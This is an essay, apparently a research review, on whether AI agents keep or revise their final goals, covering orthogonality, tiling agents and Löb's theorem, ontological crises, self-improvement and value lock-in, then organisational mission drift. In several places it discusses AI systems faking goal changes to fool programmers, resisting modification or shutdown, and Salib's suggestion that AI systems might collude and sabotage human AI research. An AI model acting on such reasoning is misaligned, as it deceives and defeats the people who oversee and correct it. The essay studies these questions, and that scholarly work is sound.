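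Defenders of goal-content integrity can reply that this is consistent with their reasoning, because the agent still judges each change by its present goal. It would rather fake a change than make one, if it could get away with it. In the fictional story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper, a paperclip maximiser first considers just promising its programmers that it will give weight to their welfare, but it changes its utility function for real because they would probably see through the promise. Later, when the old goal has lost most of its influence, the agent protects its new concern for people just as carefully. It spends considerable computing power searching itself for any hidden mechanism that might turn it back into a paperclip maximiser.

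Under this reply, the reasoning still holds, but it no longer supports the simple prediction that capable agents keep their original goals. Häggström thinks agents would rarely or never change their final goals outside special bargaining situations of this kind. How often those situations arise depends on the agent. Many organisations face them routinely, because donors, investors and regulators care about an organisation's aims, can partly observe them, and treat the organisation accordingly.

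### Could an agent think its way to a better goal?

People sometimes change their deepest aims just by thinking about them. In a 2021 paper that Häggström sets out to answer, the philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that a superintelligent AI system should be able to do the same. They imagine one whose goal is to win at the game of Go. Theorists such as Omohundro and Bostrom expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon see no reason for its insights to stop there. A superintelligence by definition greatly outperforms people in almost every domain of interest, and they count ethics among those domains. They conclude that it should also be able to ask whether winning at Go is worth a single human life.

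Häggström agrees that such a system could ask the question. He doubts that the answer would change its goal, because while thinking it over, the system would have only its present goal to compare the alternatives with.

He makes a similar point about moral beliefs. An agent may be able to consider a claim without being able to accept it, and greater intelligence can make some claims harder to accept. A cleverer agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, for example. If "negative utility" means fewer games won, then the Go player will consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, and reject it as false. If the claim instead means something that doesn't depend on the Go player's goal, such as that the killing would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, the Go player could agree that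 it is true and still not care.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems is more worthwhile, and switch goals. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had always been something like maximising paperclips until a worthier goal came along, rather than simply maximising paperclips. But as with the polio foundation's mission, a goal will always persist if we may redescribe it whenever it seems to change. Häggström concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible.

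He made the concession while considering what would have to be true for Müller and Cannon to be right. It would require that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and that knowing it compels the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute each part, and he is sceptical too, but he thinks it could be true. If it is, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser would probably abandon its goal of making paperclips.

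Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. If David Hume was right that beliefs can't motivate anyone without the help of a desire, no amount of moral knowledge would move an agent that didn't already care about morality. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on this view. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational in some deep sense, but he could still be superb at planning.

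The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It leaves open whether an agent that starts with one combination will keep it. A brilliant paperclip maximiser might be possible and still adopt a different goal after long reflection. Miller and colleagues draw a related distinction between environments. They think almost any goal could accompany almost any level of intelligence in some environments but not in all, because bargaining with powerful rivals would push intelligent agents away from some goals.

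*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* is a reply to work by the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, who doubts that final goals are as fixed as the standard argument assumes. He argues that a general AI system might revise its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. A system whose goal is to serve humanity, for example, has to work out what serving people involves and whether people who don't exist yet count. As it learned more, its answers could change so much that its designers would no longer recognise the goal they gave it.

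The orthodox reply is that the system must have some standard for telling better interpretations from worse ones, and that this standard is its real final goal, which hasn't changed. Without such a standard, the system would have nothing to move towards when it reflects. Häggström gave Lindenfors the same answer, and it has the same weakness here. It assumes that a fixed standard lies beneath every change of mind, which isn't obvious in the case of people. Bostrom remarks that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Häggström goes further, suggesting that human flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion that a superintelligence would not share. His nearest human equivalent to the single-minded AI system is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. The disagreement is about whether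 advanced AI systems will have goals as clear as the addict's, and their intelligence alone doesn't settle this.

The philosopher Steve Petersen has argued that a superintelligence might reason its way towards ethics. If its final goals are too complex for anyone to write down in advance, it will have to learn them, which in effect means reasoning about what its goals should be. Petersen thinks it would also see especially clearly that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's, so its reasoning might take other agents' goals into account. The argument doesn't apply to a system with a simple goal that it doesn't have to work out, such as making paperclips. And even a system that saw no sharp line between its goals and ours might still care only about the goals it started with.

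Häggström, following a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong, pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. If orthogonality holds in a strong form, the path could end almost anywhere, and designers could choose almost any goal and expect it to last. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, every path ends at the same goal. There could also be a limited number of endpoints, in which case designers would need to give the system a starting goal that leads to a good one. Or the path might never settle. Nobody has shown which of these is right, so although reflection could change a final goal, we know little about how often it would.

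### Agents with many goals

So far we have considered an agent with one final goal, or at least one utility function. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out, when discussing self-preservation, that an AI system may have many varied final goals, and that what serves one of them needn't serve the whole set. Staying switched on would help a system make paperclips, but if it also cares about respecting people's preferences, and people want to switch it off, its goals conflict. We can't predict what it will do unless we know its goals and how much weight each one has.

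The same reasoning applies to keeping a goal. The paperclip maker described earlier would produce 1,000 paperclips if it kept its goal and only 10 if it switched to stamps. Suppose its operators ask it to switch, and it also cares about doing what they ask. If it values honouring the request as much as *r* paperclips, keeping the goal scores 1,000 and switching scores 10 + *r*, so it will switch whenever *r* is more than 990.

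An agent's preferences can also depend on whether anyone has asked it to act differently. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it than not, but drops it when told to. An AI system could likewise prefer to carry on as it is, but prefer to stop once someone has asked it to. A request to shut down can itself be evidence that carrying on would lead to disaster. A system that cared about avoiding disaster would take that into account, and it could treat a request to change its goals in the same way.

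This objection has a good reply, at least for agents that can weigh their goals against each other. If the paperclip maker can assign a numerical value to honouring a request, then its two goals are parts of one utility function, and the original argument applies to that function. The system would give up paperclips at its operators' request, but it would have the usual reason to resist if a stranger tried to make it stop caring about its operators' requests. Having several goals can make each one easier to give up, while the agent still has reason to protect the balance between them. Thorstad's point remains important because that balance determines whether people can correct the system, and we can't infer that balance from the general argument.

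The reply fails if the agent has no settled way to weigh its goals. Heylighen (2026, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*) thinks this is normal for intelligent agents. He starts from what the psychologist Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Evolution has given animals many of these mechanisms, from pain and hunger to learned habits and social norms. They respond to different situations and often conflict, and nothing combines them into a single score. Someone who wants to lose weight may eat without restraint when hungry and remember that goal only when less hungry.

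Heylighen regards this inconsistency as an advantage, because each selector keeps the others from going to extremes. He also argues that a pure maximiser couldn't cope with the world. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider termites, rust, floods and countless other things, and how its countermeasures interact. If it replaced wood with metal to keep out termites, for example, it would have to deal with rust. The number of possibilities grows too fast for any computer to examine them all. Real intelligence therefore has to ignore most of them from the start, and Heylighen thinks its values help it do so. He argues that language models, which learn values and knowledge together from human writing, do this too, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't apply to them.

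If Heylighen is right about such agents, it is unclear what protecting their goals would involve. A dieter offered a pill that removes the wish to be thin might refuse it after lunch and accept it just before dinner, although none of the dieter's underlying values had changed. The dieter has no single present goal by which to judge the pill, so the decision depends on which selector is strongest at the time.

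His case against maximisers is less convincing. A chess program can't examine every possible continuation either, but it searches some of them, estimates the rest and plays to win. An agent can likewise use shortcuts and still have one final goal that it would protect. Wang and colleagues found fewer circular preferences in more capable language models, which fits Omohundro's argument. But a model could rank the tasks in their experiment with perfect consistency and still have no settled view about what its successors should want.

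## Could an agent that wants to keep its goals succeed?

An agent can have good reason to protect its final goals and still fail. The "realistic" agents that Everitt and colleagues describe keep theirs partly because they always predict the effects of a modification correctly. A real agent might have to make that prediction about something cleverer than itself. It might also learn that the world doesn't contain the things its goal refers to, or be unable to find the goal in its own code. But it could also make exact copies of itself, an advantage no human founder has had.

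### Trusting a cleverer successor

Suppose the paperclip maker wants to build a better paperclip maker. It can't check in advance everything its successor will do, just as nobody can predict a chess champion's every move unless they can play as well as the champion. It has to rely on more general facts, such as the successor's goals and how it makes decisions.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied whether an agent could establish trust in its successors by mathematical proof. Their agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action serves its goal, and it wants its successors to follow the same rule. They called agents that approve of such successors *tiling* agents, because the same design repeats from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) continues that work.

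This cautious design runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 about formal proof systems, which are sets of axioms and rules strong enough to do arithmetic. Such a system trusts itself about a statement when it can prove that, if it proves the statement, the statement is true. According to Löb's theorem, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains it, a system can trust itself in this way only about statements it can already prove, and it doesn't need the trust for those.

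The proof is related to the liar paradox. For any statement C, a technique of Kurt Gödel's lets us write a sentence L that amounts to "if the system proves L, then C is true". Now suppose that the system can prove "if the system proves C, then C is true".

1. If the system ever proved L, it could also prove that it had done so, because checking a proof is mechanical. L and that fact together imply C, so the system would prove C as well.
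2. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if the system proves L, then it proves C".
3. Because it trusts itself about C, it can go on to prove "if the system proves L, then C is true".
4. But that sentence is L, so the system has proved L.
5. By the first step, it also proves C.

It makes no difference whether C is true. A system that proves "if 0 = 1 is provable in this system, then 0 = 1" also proves that 0 = 1, so no consistent system can prove that conditional.

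For the paperclip maker, C is a statement such as "this action will lead to more paperclips". It knows that its successor will act only after proving a statement of this kind. To approve the successor, it has to infer "the action is good" from "the successor will have proved that the action is good". If both use the same proof system, Löb's theorem blocks this step for every action that the paperclip maker can't already prove to be good. The paperclip maker would act on such a proof if it found one itself, yet it can't approve of another agent doing so, even one that reasons exactly as it does. *Tiling Agents*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, calls this problem the Löbian obstacle.

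The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Call ordinary arithmetic level 0. Level 1 adds axioms stating that whatever level 0 proves is true, level 2 adds the same kind of axioms about level 1, and so on. An agent at level 5 can approve a successor at level 4, because its own axioms imply that whatever level 4 proves is true. That successor can approve one at level 3. After five handovers the agent is at level 0, and its next successor will have to use something weaker than ordinary arithmetic. Starting at level 500 only postpones this. The successors may be faster and have more memory, but each generation accepts fewer things as proved than the one before, which is the opposite of what the first agent wanted.

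Relaxing the standard carelessly causes a different failure, which *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each morning it reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed eventually, so it doesn't need to press it today. Because it reasons this way every morning, it never presses the button.

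Most later proposals use probability instead of proof. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a well-developed example, the *logical inductor*, which is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The prices must prevent any trader using an efficiently computable strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For instance, if no efficient method predicts the distant digits of pi, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a particular distant digit is a 7.

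Unlike the proof system, a logical inductor can trust its later probabilities. Roughly speaking, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 95 per cent, it gives the statement a probability of at least 95 per cent now. This holds even if it otherwise gives the statement a low probability and has no information about what will raise it.

An agent that defers to its later beliefs has to make an exception for sentences such as "tomorrow you will give this sentence a probability below 50 per cent". If tomorrow's probability is 50 per cent or more, the sentence is false, so today's self shouldn't defer to that probability. Garrabrant and colleagues' *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) allows for this by giving a logical inductor only limited-precision access to its later beliefs, so that it can't condition on their exact probabilities.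 The inductor also learns to expect that a search of any specified length will find no contradiction in its own axioms, although it never becomes certain that they are consistent.

This lets an agent trust its own future beliefs, but an agent that builds a successor also has to trust the successor's decisions. A paperclip maker could trust its successor's beliefs completely even if the successor used them to make stamps. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm doesn't make decisions. It is also too inefficient to use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is.

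Demski and colleagues study trust in decisions, and define one agent as trusting another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They sketch proofs for agents that follow *updateless decision theory*, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it knew what situation it would be in. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy at the outset. Such an agent never gains by modifying itself, as long as its rewards depend on its behaviour and not on its inner workings. But it settles everything in that first calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust.

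In a more realistic version of the theory, the agent makes each decision as it comes up, and it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose someone offers an agent a red button and a green button, wipes its memory of what it pressed, and offers them again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80 per cent sure that its other choice is red, it expects 0.8 × $5 = $4 from red and only 0.2 × $10 = $2 from green, so it presses red. An agent like this would have a reason to rebuild itself. Demski and colleagues can rule that out only by assuming the agent never faces such traps, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

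The Löbian obstacle therefore limits only agents that insist on proof, and few real agents do. People routinely hand over firms and families to successors without it. But an agent that settles for high probability accepts a small risk at each handover, and the risks accumulate. If it plans to modify itself a billion times and wants a 99 per cent chance of keeping its goal throughout, the risk each time can be only about one in 100 billion.

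### When the world turns out to be different

A successor that sincerely accepts the old goal still has to apply it to the world as the successor now understands it. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, named the difficulty this can cause an *ontological crisis*. An ontology here is an agent's model of its environment, including the things it assumes exist. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent's utility function is defined in terms of their movement. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not fundamental and may not appear in its model. The utility function is unchanged, but the agent can no longer use it to score the states it now believes in.

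When an agent's theory of the world changes, the possible translations of its goal into the new theory can differ greatly. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that fuels contained a substance called phlogiston, which escaped when they burned. An agent from that period might have the final goal of keeping as much phlogiston as possible in a store of charcoal. If it later learned modern chemistry, it would discover that phlogiston doesn't exist. If it then read its goal literally, it would have no reason to prefer one future to another, or even to protect the goal, because every possible future contains zero phlogiston.

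It might decide instead that the goal had always been to stop the charcoal from burning, or to keep the energy in the store. Under the old theory, the agent didn't have to choose between these readings, because both meant preventing fires. But they lead to different choices when someone offers to replace the charcoal with batteries that hold more energy. Wanting to keep its goal doesn't help the agent decide, because it first has to know which reading is its goal.

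De Blanc proposed a rule for translating goals that uses only the structure of the two models. The rule maps each state in the new model to a state in the old one, or to a mixture of several, and maps old states back to the new model. The best translation is the one that lets each model most closely reproduce the other's predictions. For example, translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting there what an action would do, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting directly in the new model. The models should also predict similar observations.

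De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, but it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it learns that there are five places. The best translation he found in ten computer searches matched each end with the same end in the old model, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle place almost equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

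The ends of the corridor are easy to translate because the agent can see them. If its goal had been to stand in the third of the four places, the same translation would score the fourth place in the new corridor at 1, the middle place at about 0.5 and the others at 0, so the agent would go to the fourth. But the goal could equally be read as standing third from the left, however long the corridor is. The translation rule decides between these readings, and the designers could have chosen a different rule.

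De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and large models would need too much computation. He suggests that programmers could apply a rule like this before they switch an agent on, so that it starts with its goal translated into every model it might adopt. But they would need to describe all those models in advance, which is hard if the agent will discover things they don't know.

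Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since its inputs remain the same kind of thing whatever it believes causes them. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people usually want an agent to change the world, and an agent that cares only about its inputs may tamper with them, as Omohundro's chess robot could by altering its register of victories. An agent could also refuse to revise its ontology, but then it couldn't become very powerful.

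Many goals will be easy to translate into the terms of a new theory. A chemist who gave up phlogiston still knew how to put out a fire, and people who learn that a table is mostly empty space keep using it. Translation is harder when a goal refers to something the new theory splits up or drops, or when the agent faces a situation that the old theory gave nobody a reason to consider. A very capable agent would presumably meet both problems more often.

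### An AI system with its own alignment problem

The agents discussed so far knew what their goals were. The law professor Peter Salib doubts that an AI system built by present methods would know its own. People usually predict that an AI system able to improve itself will do so, since greater capability is useful for almost any goal. Salib (2024) disputes this prediction in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He argues that if people should be afraid to build something more capable than themselves without knowing that it shares their goals, an AI system should be too.

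He imagines a paperclip maker, AI1, deciding whether to build a more capable system, AI2. If AI1 gives AI2 a different goal, such as collecting steel, AI2 may take apart the hardware AI1 runs on. Giving AI2 a copy of AI1's own goal may be no better. If AI1 gets credit only for the paperclips AI1 makes, and AI2 only for those AI2 makes, then AI1 has built a stronger competitor.

AI1 could avoid this by having a single scoring function reward them both for the same paperclips. Salib's main argument is that even this wouldn't be enough, because a system may end up caring about something other than the function developers used to train it. AI1 earned its reward in training by bending metal into paperclips, so it may have come to value bending metal for its own sake. AI2, trained with the same function, may find that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting. AI2 would then score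 better than AI1, but this would be a disaster for AI1 because AI2 would use up metal that AI1 wants to bend.

Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI system to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest needed a key, and during training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then gave the system twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Like the neural network that ran to the corner of the maze instead of the cheese, the system had learned to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

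AI1 can easily copy the scoring function, because its developers wrote it down. It can't copy the goals it has learned so easily, because they are spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to read. To pass those goals to a successor that learns for itself, it would first have to solve much the same problem that people have with AI1. If it got this wrong, it couldn't rely on the successor to correct the mistake. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib points out that a system whose goals had changed would want to preserve its new goals, not restore the old ones.

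Some kinds of improvement don't involve any training. AI1 could make a million exact copies of itself, all with the same goals. But if its goal is for AI1 to bend metal, each copy may want to do the bending itself. Salib expects such self-centred goals to be common because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. He adds that large groups, such as corporations and governments, often act in ways that differ from their members' goals. AI1 could also move to faster hardware, which he considers less risky, though he suspects that a mind running at enormous speed would find different things worth doing.

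Whether AI1 would hold back depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: recognising the danger, improving themselves, and aligning what they build. Salib thinks they will probably acquire them in that order, because most people can follow the arguments about AI risk, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment turned out to be the easiest of the three, AI systems would improve themselves without pausing, but people would probably have solved alignment by then too.

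His argument shows that self-improvement is risky for AI1, but the risk may still be worth taking. An upgrade that doubled the paperclip maker's output would be worth having if the risk of becoming a stamp maker were below about 50 per cent. If the upgrade multiplied output by ten, to 10,000 paperclips, the paperclip maker would accept a risk of up to 90 per cent.

Salib's case is stronger if AI1 can wait, because it would then turn down some risks that it would otherwise take. Suppose it could work on alignment first and then double its output safely, with the delay reducing the total by 5 per cent. Waiting would yield 1,900 paperclips, more than it could expect from upgrading at once if the risk of losing its goal is above about 5 per cent. An agent that expects a rival to overtake it, or its owners to replace it, has more reason to hurry. Salib hopes that a small number of AI systems could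 agree among themselves to hold back, perhaps by showing one another their code, and might sabotage human research to stop people from building a better system.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view, that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will do so. It suggests that a system built by present methods might work out how to build a more comprehensible one. That would remove much of the difficulty Salib describes, which arises because nobody can read a trained network's goals. The difficulty would also be smaller for an agent with a very simple goal, which is easier to write down and check, or for one that found a faster way to run the same computation and could prove the results would be identical.

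The plateau has not appeared so far. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the document that the AI company Anthropic published with its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which refers to recent models' ability to "accelerate their own development". This doesn't refute Salib's account of what an AI system would have reason to do, because companies direct that work and decide which models to train. It does mean that any reluctance an AI system had wouldn't be enough to protect its goals. The system would also need some power over its developers' decisions.

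### Copying a goal exactly

If building a better successor is so risky, an agent might do well to keep a perfect record of what it wants now. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can do with their minds, could perfectly preserve detailed specifications of many different values far into the future. They think institutions run by AGI could then pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Their argument applies to bad values as much as to good ones.

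The reasoning starts from the fact that computers can copy files more accurately than people can pass on convictions. A human founder has to talk, write and set an example, and every listener takes in something slightly different. A computer can copy a file bit by bit, check the copy against the original and repair any differences. It can also keep copies in many places, so that a fire or a war is unlikely to destroy them all.

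Some invented numbers show how much the checking matters. Suppose that each generation passes a goal on correctly with a probability of 99 per cent. The chance that the goal survives 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Now suppose that each generation makes three independent copies, takes a majority vote among them and corrects any copy that disagrees. The vote comes out right if all three copies are right or if exactly two are:

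0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

The probability that the goal survives 100 generations is 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or about 0.97. With more copies, the chance of losing the goal falls very quickly.

| Copies in each generation | Chance of surviving 100 generations | Chance of surviving a million generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | practically 0 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.00005 |
| 11 | more than 0.9999999 | 0.9996 |

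Real computers copy files correctly far more than 99 per cent of the time, so the actual figures would be better. But the result depends on how often the copies are compared. If three lines of copies run separately for 100 generations at 99 per cent reliability, each has a 0.37 chance of still being right. If they are compared only at the end, by majority vote, the chance that at least two are right is about 0.30, which is worse than having a single copy.

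The copies also have to fail independently. Suppose one error in ten has a shared cause that spoils every copy at once, giving a 0.1 per cent chance of losing them all in each generation. Three copies then survive 100 generations with a probability of about 0.88 instead of 0.97. Adding more copies cannot raise this above 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. The shared cause could be a bug in the software that compares the copies, or an owner who decides to edit them all. Locked-in values would be far safer from accidents than from someone who could change them and wanted to.

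Exact copying would be most useful to an agent that kept its goals in a separate file, because it could then learn without changing them. In present neural networks, what the network knows and what it aims at depend on the same weights, so a perfect copy has the same goals but also knows nothing new. Exact copying can therefore protect the goals of an agent that stays as it is, but this debate is about agents that become more capable.

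Even a separate file would protect only the record of a goal. Error correction works by comparing each copy with an original, but when a successor applies the goal to a situation its builders never imagined, there is no original answer to check against. The phlogiston agent could store its goal on a thousand machines without an error and still not know what to do about the batteries. Similarly, lawyers can keep every word of a charity's charter in force while its trustees come to read the words differently. In *The control problem*, a forum exchange, one writer imagines an aligned AI system whose successor has enough error correction to last until the heat death of the universe. Another objects that error correction doesn't carry over from one level of a system's operation to another. The objection is slightly overstated, since one can test behaviour as well as files, but a test covers only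 the situations that somebody has thought of.

An agent could also store a working copy of itself along with its goal, so that its successors could consult the copy whenever they were unsure what the goal meant. This would be an advantage over an organisation with a charter, whose founders are eventually no longer there to ask. But the copy would first have to learn about the situation it was judging, perhaps including new physics or chemistry, and learning might change how it interpreted the goal. If it learned too little for that to happen, it would have to rely on the successors' account of most of what it was judging.

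## How do organisations lose or replace their missions?

An organisation can keep its charter unchanged, but the people who carry it out are also influenced by their careers, their habits and their need for outside funding. Since the early twentieth century, sociologists have studied how these pressures change what organisations do. Most of the classic studies follow a single organisation closely, so they are better evidence of how missions change than of how often they do.

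### Leaders with interests of their own

The best-known explanation comes from Michels's *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book on political parties. Michels, a sociologist, had worked for the German Social Democratic Party, then the largest and best-organised socialist party in the world. The party stood for revolution and democracy, but he argued that a few leaders had taken control of it and that the same would happen in any large organisation.

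His argument starts with size. Small workers' organisations kept their leaders under tight control. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to be elected, and nobody could begin wage talks without written authority signed by every member. Any member could inspect the accounts, which taught people bookkeeping and prepared them to take over the leadership. Some English trade unions chose their delegates by lot.

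These methods break down as an organisation grows. Ten thousand people can't hold a discussion, and the work begins to require knowledge of law, finance and parliamentary procedure. Members hand it over to salaried officials, who learn things nobody else knows and become hard to replace. Politics also becomes a career. Of the 141 students at the German party's school in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it as soon as they finished, and 40 had to go back to manual labour.

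Leaders who are hard to replace can get their way by threatening to leave. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian parliament's lower house resigned their seats because they disagreed with ordinary party members about a general strike. All but three won re-election.

Control by a few leaders does not in itself change a party's purpose, since they could still run it for the sake of the revolution. Drochon, in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, explains how one led to the other. Officials who had once been workers now drew a salary from the party, lived more like the lower middle class and brought up their children accordingly. Anything that endangered the party also endangered their living, so they put its survival ahead of its programme. Michels later used this to explain why Europe's socialist parties had not opposed the First World War, as their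 ideology suggested they should. They depended on the national state for their existence and could not risk fighting it.

This can happen without hypocrisy, and Michels thought the leaders mostly meant well. An official may sincerely believe that the party should avoid trouble this year so that it is strong enough for a revolution later. If the same reasoning applies every year, the revolution never comes, just as the agent in the procrastination paradox never presses its button.

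The explanation applies only if leaders' interests differ from the mission and members can't easily supervise or dismiss their leaders. It is also weaker if the members never shared the official goal. Drochon notes that many ordinary Social Democrats wanted better living conditions more than they wanted a revolution, so their leaders may have been following their members' wishes.

### Rules and measures that become ends

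Junior staff can displace a mission too, even if they gain nothing by it. In an essay of 1940, which he reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) explained how officials come to value rules for their own sake. He broke the process into four steps:

1. An organisation needs its staff to behave reliably, so it teaches them to follow the rules strictly.
2. The staff become attached to the rules themselves and stop thinking of them as means to a purpose.
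3. A case comes up that the authors of the rules did not foresee, and the staff apply the rules anyway.
4. The habits that make the organisation efficient in general therefore make it fail in that case.

Merton's argument depends mostly on the second step. He compares an organisation to an engineer who makes a bridge stronger than it needs to be. If officials were only just devoted enough to the rules, some would bend them under pressure, so the organisation instils more devotion than the work requires. Officials direct the extra devotion towards the details of procedure. Promotion by seniority and a secure pension add to the effect, because an official who sticks to the rules has little to fear. Officials also take pride in their craft and resist changes that others impose on them.

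Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. The naturalisation bureau ruled that he had broken his residence by going to the Antarctic, although he had gone with an American expedition, on an American-flagged ship, to a base on land the United States claimed. The bureau said it had no authority to treat the base as American soil.

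The case is less clear than Merton suggests. A clerk who settled a territorial claim to help one applicant might have caused worse problems than the delay to Balchen's papers. Merton was also illustrating a theory he was proposing, so his essay doesn't show how common the process is. But it does identify a change that nobody chooses. He thought that people inside an organisation seldom fully realise what has happened, because the rules have come to mean so much to them. He also noted that dissatisfied customers can leave a private firm for a competitor, whereas people who need a government office usually can't. An organisation is therefore more likely to keep putting its rules ahead of its purpose if the people it serves have nowhere else to go.

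Measures can displace a mission in a similar way. Suppose an employment office exists to find people jobs, and an adviser works there 40 hours a week. The adviser could spend two hours with each of 20 clients and find jobs for 10 of them, or half an hour with each of 80 clients and find jobs for only 8. If managers count interviews, the second method looks four times as good, although it finds fewer people jobs. Kerr called this rewarding A while hoping for B.

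In a 2003 study, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt measured an extreme version of the problem in Chicago's public schools. They looked for classes whose test scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose pupils had given suspiciously similar strings of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously on standardised tests in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. The frequency of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. The estimate excludes legal ways of raising scores without improving education, such as drilling pupils in test technique. It also isn't evidence that most teachers had stopped caring whether children learned.

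A measure is most likely to replace an organisation's real goal when the goal is hard to observe and people's pay or reputation depends on the measure. For example, a school can know every pupil's test score but may never find out how well it educated them.

### Support that comes at a price

An organisation whose staff remain devoted to its mission may still need help from people with other aims. Philip Selznick's 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is the classic study of what can follow. Congress created the TVA in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop one of the poorest regions of the United States. Its leaders said they would work through local institutions instead of imposing plans from Washington.

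In farming, this meant handing much of the programme to the region's agricultural colleges and their advisers, who had close ties to the main farmers' lobby and to better-off farmers. Selznick called this arrangement *cooptation*, meaning that an organisation brings outsiders into its decision-making to avert a threat to itself. The TVA gained influential local allies, who helped protect its electricity programme from opponents. But the allies also began to influence policy. The TVA's agricultural staff sided with them against other federal agencies trying to help poorer farmers, and helped overturn a policy of keeping a wide strip of land around the new reservoirs in public ownership.

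Ansar's *The Fate of Ideals in the Real World* (2017) summarises Selznick's story as one of ideals thwarted by political pressure. That is fair, but the TVA's leaders may also have made a reasonable bargain, since without local allies they might have lost the electricity programme as well. They resemble the paperclip maker that changes its utility function so that Alice will be nice to it. Unlike Alice, who has no further say once she gets her reward, the TVA's allies stayed inside the organisation and could influence its later decisions.

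*Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the early years of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), puts more weight than Philip Selznick did on political conflict and "ruthless domination". If that is right, accommodation with local groups explains less of what became of the TVA than Selznick thought.

Outsiders who control an organisation's money can influence its mission without sharing in its decisions. According to *resource dependence* theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in 1978, organisations tend to meet the demands of whoever supplies their essential resources. Finney and McGranahan (1972) had already described such a case in detail in *Community Support and Goal Displacement in a Poor People's Cooperative Farm*. They studied a vegetable farm in one of the poorest counties of the American South, to which they gave the pseudonym Cotton County.

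The farm grew out of a health centre whose doctors often had to prescribe food. Black families in the area had an average income of about $900 a year, and many couldn't afford even food stamps. When the centre's staff suggested garden clubs, nearly 900 families showed interest, so the staff decided to start a cooperative farm instead. They started it in 1968 with a federal grant of $152,000. The farm was meant to give its members free or cheap vegetables and pay them for part-time work.

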